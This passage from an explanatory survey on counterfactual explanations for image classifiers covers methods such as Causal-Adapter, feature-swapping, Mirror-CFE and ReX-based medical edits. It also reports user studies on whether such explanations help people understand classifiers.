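Causal-Adapter preserves the original picture far better, but a score of 52 for beards is still low. The hierarchical autoencoder does better on age and baldness. Its developers tuned it with feedback from classifiers after the main training, and *Causal-Adapter* attributes visible artefacts to this tuning. A high effectiveness score can therefore have the same weakness as a high flip rate. On CelebA-HQ, adding or removing a smile and then undoing the change left an average pixel error of 0.028 with Causal-Adapter, compared with 0.183 for an earlier diffusion model.

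Even perfect scores would not make a counterfactual identifiable. In the jaw and forehead example, the models with and without the quarter turn both pass all three tests. They leave the picture unchanged when nothing is altered, produce the right population of old faces, and restore the young face when the ageing is undone. Yet they produce different old faces for the same young man.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a stricter composition test, in which a change made in several steps should give the same picture as the same change made at once. Both models would also pass this test, because each step recovers the person's hidden inputs exactly before making the next picture. Monteiro and colleagues explain that the three properties hold in every causal model. A function that has them could therefore come from some causal model, but the tests can't identify the true one because many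 models have these properties.

An experiment in *Causal-Adapter* shows that a wrong causal diagram may have little effect on some scores. It used artificial pictures of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. After a change to the pendulum, the average error in its angle was 0.011 with the wrong diagram and 0.014 with the right one. The mistake was clearer after a change to the light, when the error in the shadow's length was 0.104 with the wrong diagram and 0.051 with the right one. The researchers could measure these errors because they knew the physics of the scene.

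### Relying less on a generator

If the generator is the source of the confusion, one can try to do without it. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, take the new content from a real image. Their method compares the image to explain, x, with an image x′ that the classifier already assigns to the target class. Partway through the classifier, each image is a grid of cells, and each cell holds a list of features. The method replaces some cells of x with cells of x′:

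$$h(x^*)=(1-a)\odot h(x)+a\odot P\,h(x').$$

Here h gives the grid of features, a is 1 for the cells to replace and 0 for the rest, and P specifies which cell of x′ goes where. The aim is to flip the label with as few replacements as possible. The full version of the search tries every swap, keeps the one that raises the target class's score most, and repeats until the label changes. For the bird classifier, which has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each step tries up to 49 × 49 = 2,401 swaps.

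Turning one bird species into a similar one took 5.3 swaps on average, and 97% of the selected regions lay on the bird. When the researchers used different images of the same target species as x′, the most important region in x stayed the same 78% of the time.

However, the swap takes place among the classifier's internal features, so the classifier never sees the composite image, which only illustrates the swap for the user. In one example, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Swapping also does not separate features that share a region, so a mouth copied from a photograph of a laughing person brings both the smile and the open lips with it.

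Mirror-CFE takes its direction from the classifier's last layer of features. There the boundary between two classes is flat, like a mirror. If w·z + b is the score for the target class relative to the original one, the method moves the features z along

$$z_k=z-2k\,\frac{w\cdot z+b}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

(The published formula divides by the length of w only once, which gives the same result only if that length is 1.) At k = 0.5 the features reach the boundary, and at k = 1 they reach the mirror image of the starting point, where the two classes have swapped confidences. If the starting score is −4, for example, confidence in the target class rises from 2% at the start to 50% at k = 0.5 and 98% at k = 1. The user can watch the picture change as k increases.

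Chowdhury and colleagues still have to train a decoder to make pictures from these features, partly with a second network that scores how real the pictures look. When they simply rewarded the decoder for staying close to the original, it learned to add invisible noise, so they switched to a reward that makes distances between pictures roughly proportional to distances between features. For larger images they also had to pass details of the original around the last layer, because the features alone gave blurred or artificial results.

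The decoder therefore determines what the image looks like once the classifier has determined where the features move. If the classifier's features record only how open the mouth is, the decoder has to fill in whether the person is smiling, and its training pictures would make a smile more likely. But when Chowdhury and colleagues tested a classifier for slightly open mouths on CelebA-HQ, Mirror-CFE made small, local edits that preserved the person's identity better than C3LT did. The detail it carries over from the original image probably helps.

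Kelly and colleagues use no generator. For an image that the classifier labels healthy, their method finds the most similar image that it labels diseased. A tool called ReX has already covered parts of that diseased image in many combinations to find a smallest set of pixels that is enough for the label "diseased". In the version that worked best, removing these pixels also has to change the label. The method collects the brightness values of these pixels and marks a small rectangle at the same place in the healthy image. It then gradually shifts the pixels in the rectangle towards the collected values until the label flips. If this fails, it tries a larger rectangle. Finally, it smooths the edges.

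One study tested its method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labelled negative. The method flipped the labels of 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and 67% of the skin images within 0.48. A GAN and a diffusion model also flipped many labels, but they changed the images much more. The GAN's counterfactuals resembled each other far more than the original images did, which suggests that it applied nearly the same change to every patient's image.

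The comparison favours small edits by design, and those that flip a label may be adversarial. The method also transfers brightness values without their arrangement, so the rectangle need not look like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier rather than simulate a disease. The edit proves that a bright patch can make the classifier predict a tumour, but a scan with such a patch may be unlike its training scans, so the edit may reveal little about how the classifier recognises real tumours. Kelly and colleagues have yet to test whether clinicians find the pictures useful.

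### What people learn from counterfactuals

Few researchers test counterfactuals on people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey that found user evaluations in only 36 of 127 papers on the subject.

Goyal and colleagues used their swapped regions to teach people to tell bird species apart. In each session a participant learned two species from 9 pictures and then classified 5 new pictures from memory. After a wrong answer during training, some participants saw the regions that distinguished the two birds, some saw a saliency map, and the rest learned only that the answer was wrong. The 26 participants, graduate students in machine learning, completed about six sessions each. They classified 78.8% of the test pictures correctly after training with counterfactuals, 74.3% after training with saliency maps and 71.1% after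 training without an explanation.

These differences are weak evidence. Goyal and colleagues give a confidence level of 87% for the advantage over no explanation and 51% for the advantage over saliency maps, both below the customary 95%. A smaller group of nine people who knew nothing about machine learning improved more, from 61.7% to 72.4%. The experiment also measured how well people learned about birds, which they can do well from a picture that doesn't show how the classifier works.

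Delaney and colleagues asked people to make their own counterfactuals for misclassified digits and simple drawings, then compared the results with those of several methods. The methods searched for small changes, but people made larger ones that brought the image closer to a typical member of the other class. These edits show what people find natural as an explanation, but they can't be used to judge whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier, because someone who redraws a badly written 8 shows what an 8 should look like, regardless of which features the classifier responds to.

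More recent work on tabular data also suggests that the closest counterfactual is often not the one people want. In a pilot study with 20 participants, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people's preferred counterfactuals matched the closest ones in 64% of cases. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals on qualities such as how satisfying they were. However, people may well be satisfied with an explanation that misrepresents the classifier. For example, a picture of a broad smile would probably satisfy most users of a smile detector, even if the detector relied on something else.

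*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) let 24 participants change an attribute of a bird and see how the explanation changed. Such a tool would help a user separate the effect of a smile from that of an open mouth. But the explanations were hand-made mock-ups, so the study explores how people use the tool and doesn't test whether a real method gives them accurate answers.

The most direct evidence comes from *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), because the researchers knew which features their classifier used. They generated pictures of two imaginary block animals whose legs are in different positions. In the training data, the animals' colour and the shape of the blocks were also related to the class, while the background and posture were not. The classifier was an invertible network, so the researchers could change its features and turn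 the result back into a picture without a separate generator.

Participants had to say which of five attributes mattered to the classifier. One group saw counterfactuals. Another saw only a grid of ordinary pictures, sorted by the classifier's output. After exclusions, these groups had 62 and 71 members. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Attribute | Relevant? | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals |
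|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | yes | 85.9% | 100% |
| Colour of the animal | yes | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Shape of the blocks | yes | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | no | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | no | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped people notice the bias in colour, which was hard to see in the sorted pictures, but made them worse at judging the background. A third group, which saw highlighted concepts instead, averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

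Sixt and colleagues traced the errors about the background to very slight changes in its colour in the counterfactuals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background colour shifted by an average of 0.045, compared with 0.662 for the position of the legs. Of the 21 participants who mentioned seeing the background change, 12 concluded that it mattered to the classifier. They were not entirely wrong, since changing only the background flipped the classifier's label in 2.6% of cases, not far below the 3.9% for the shape of the blocks. But changing the background did not consistently favour either animal.
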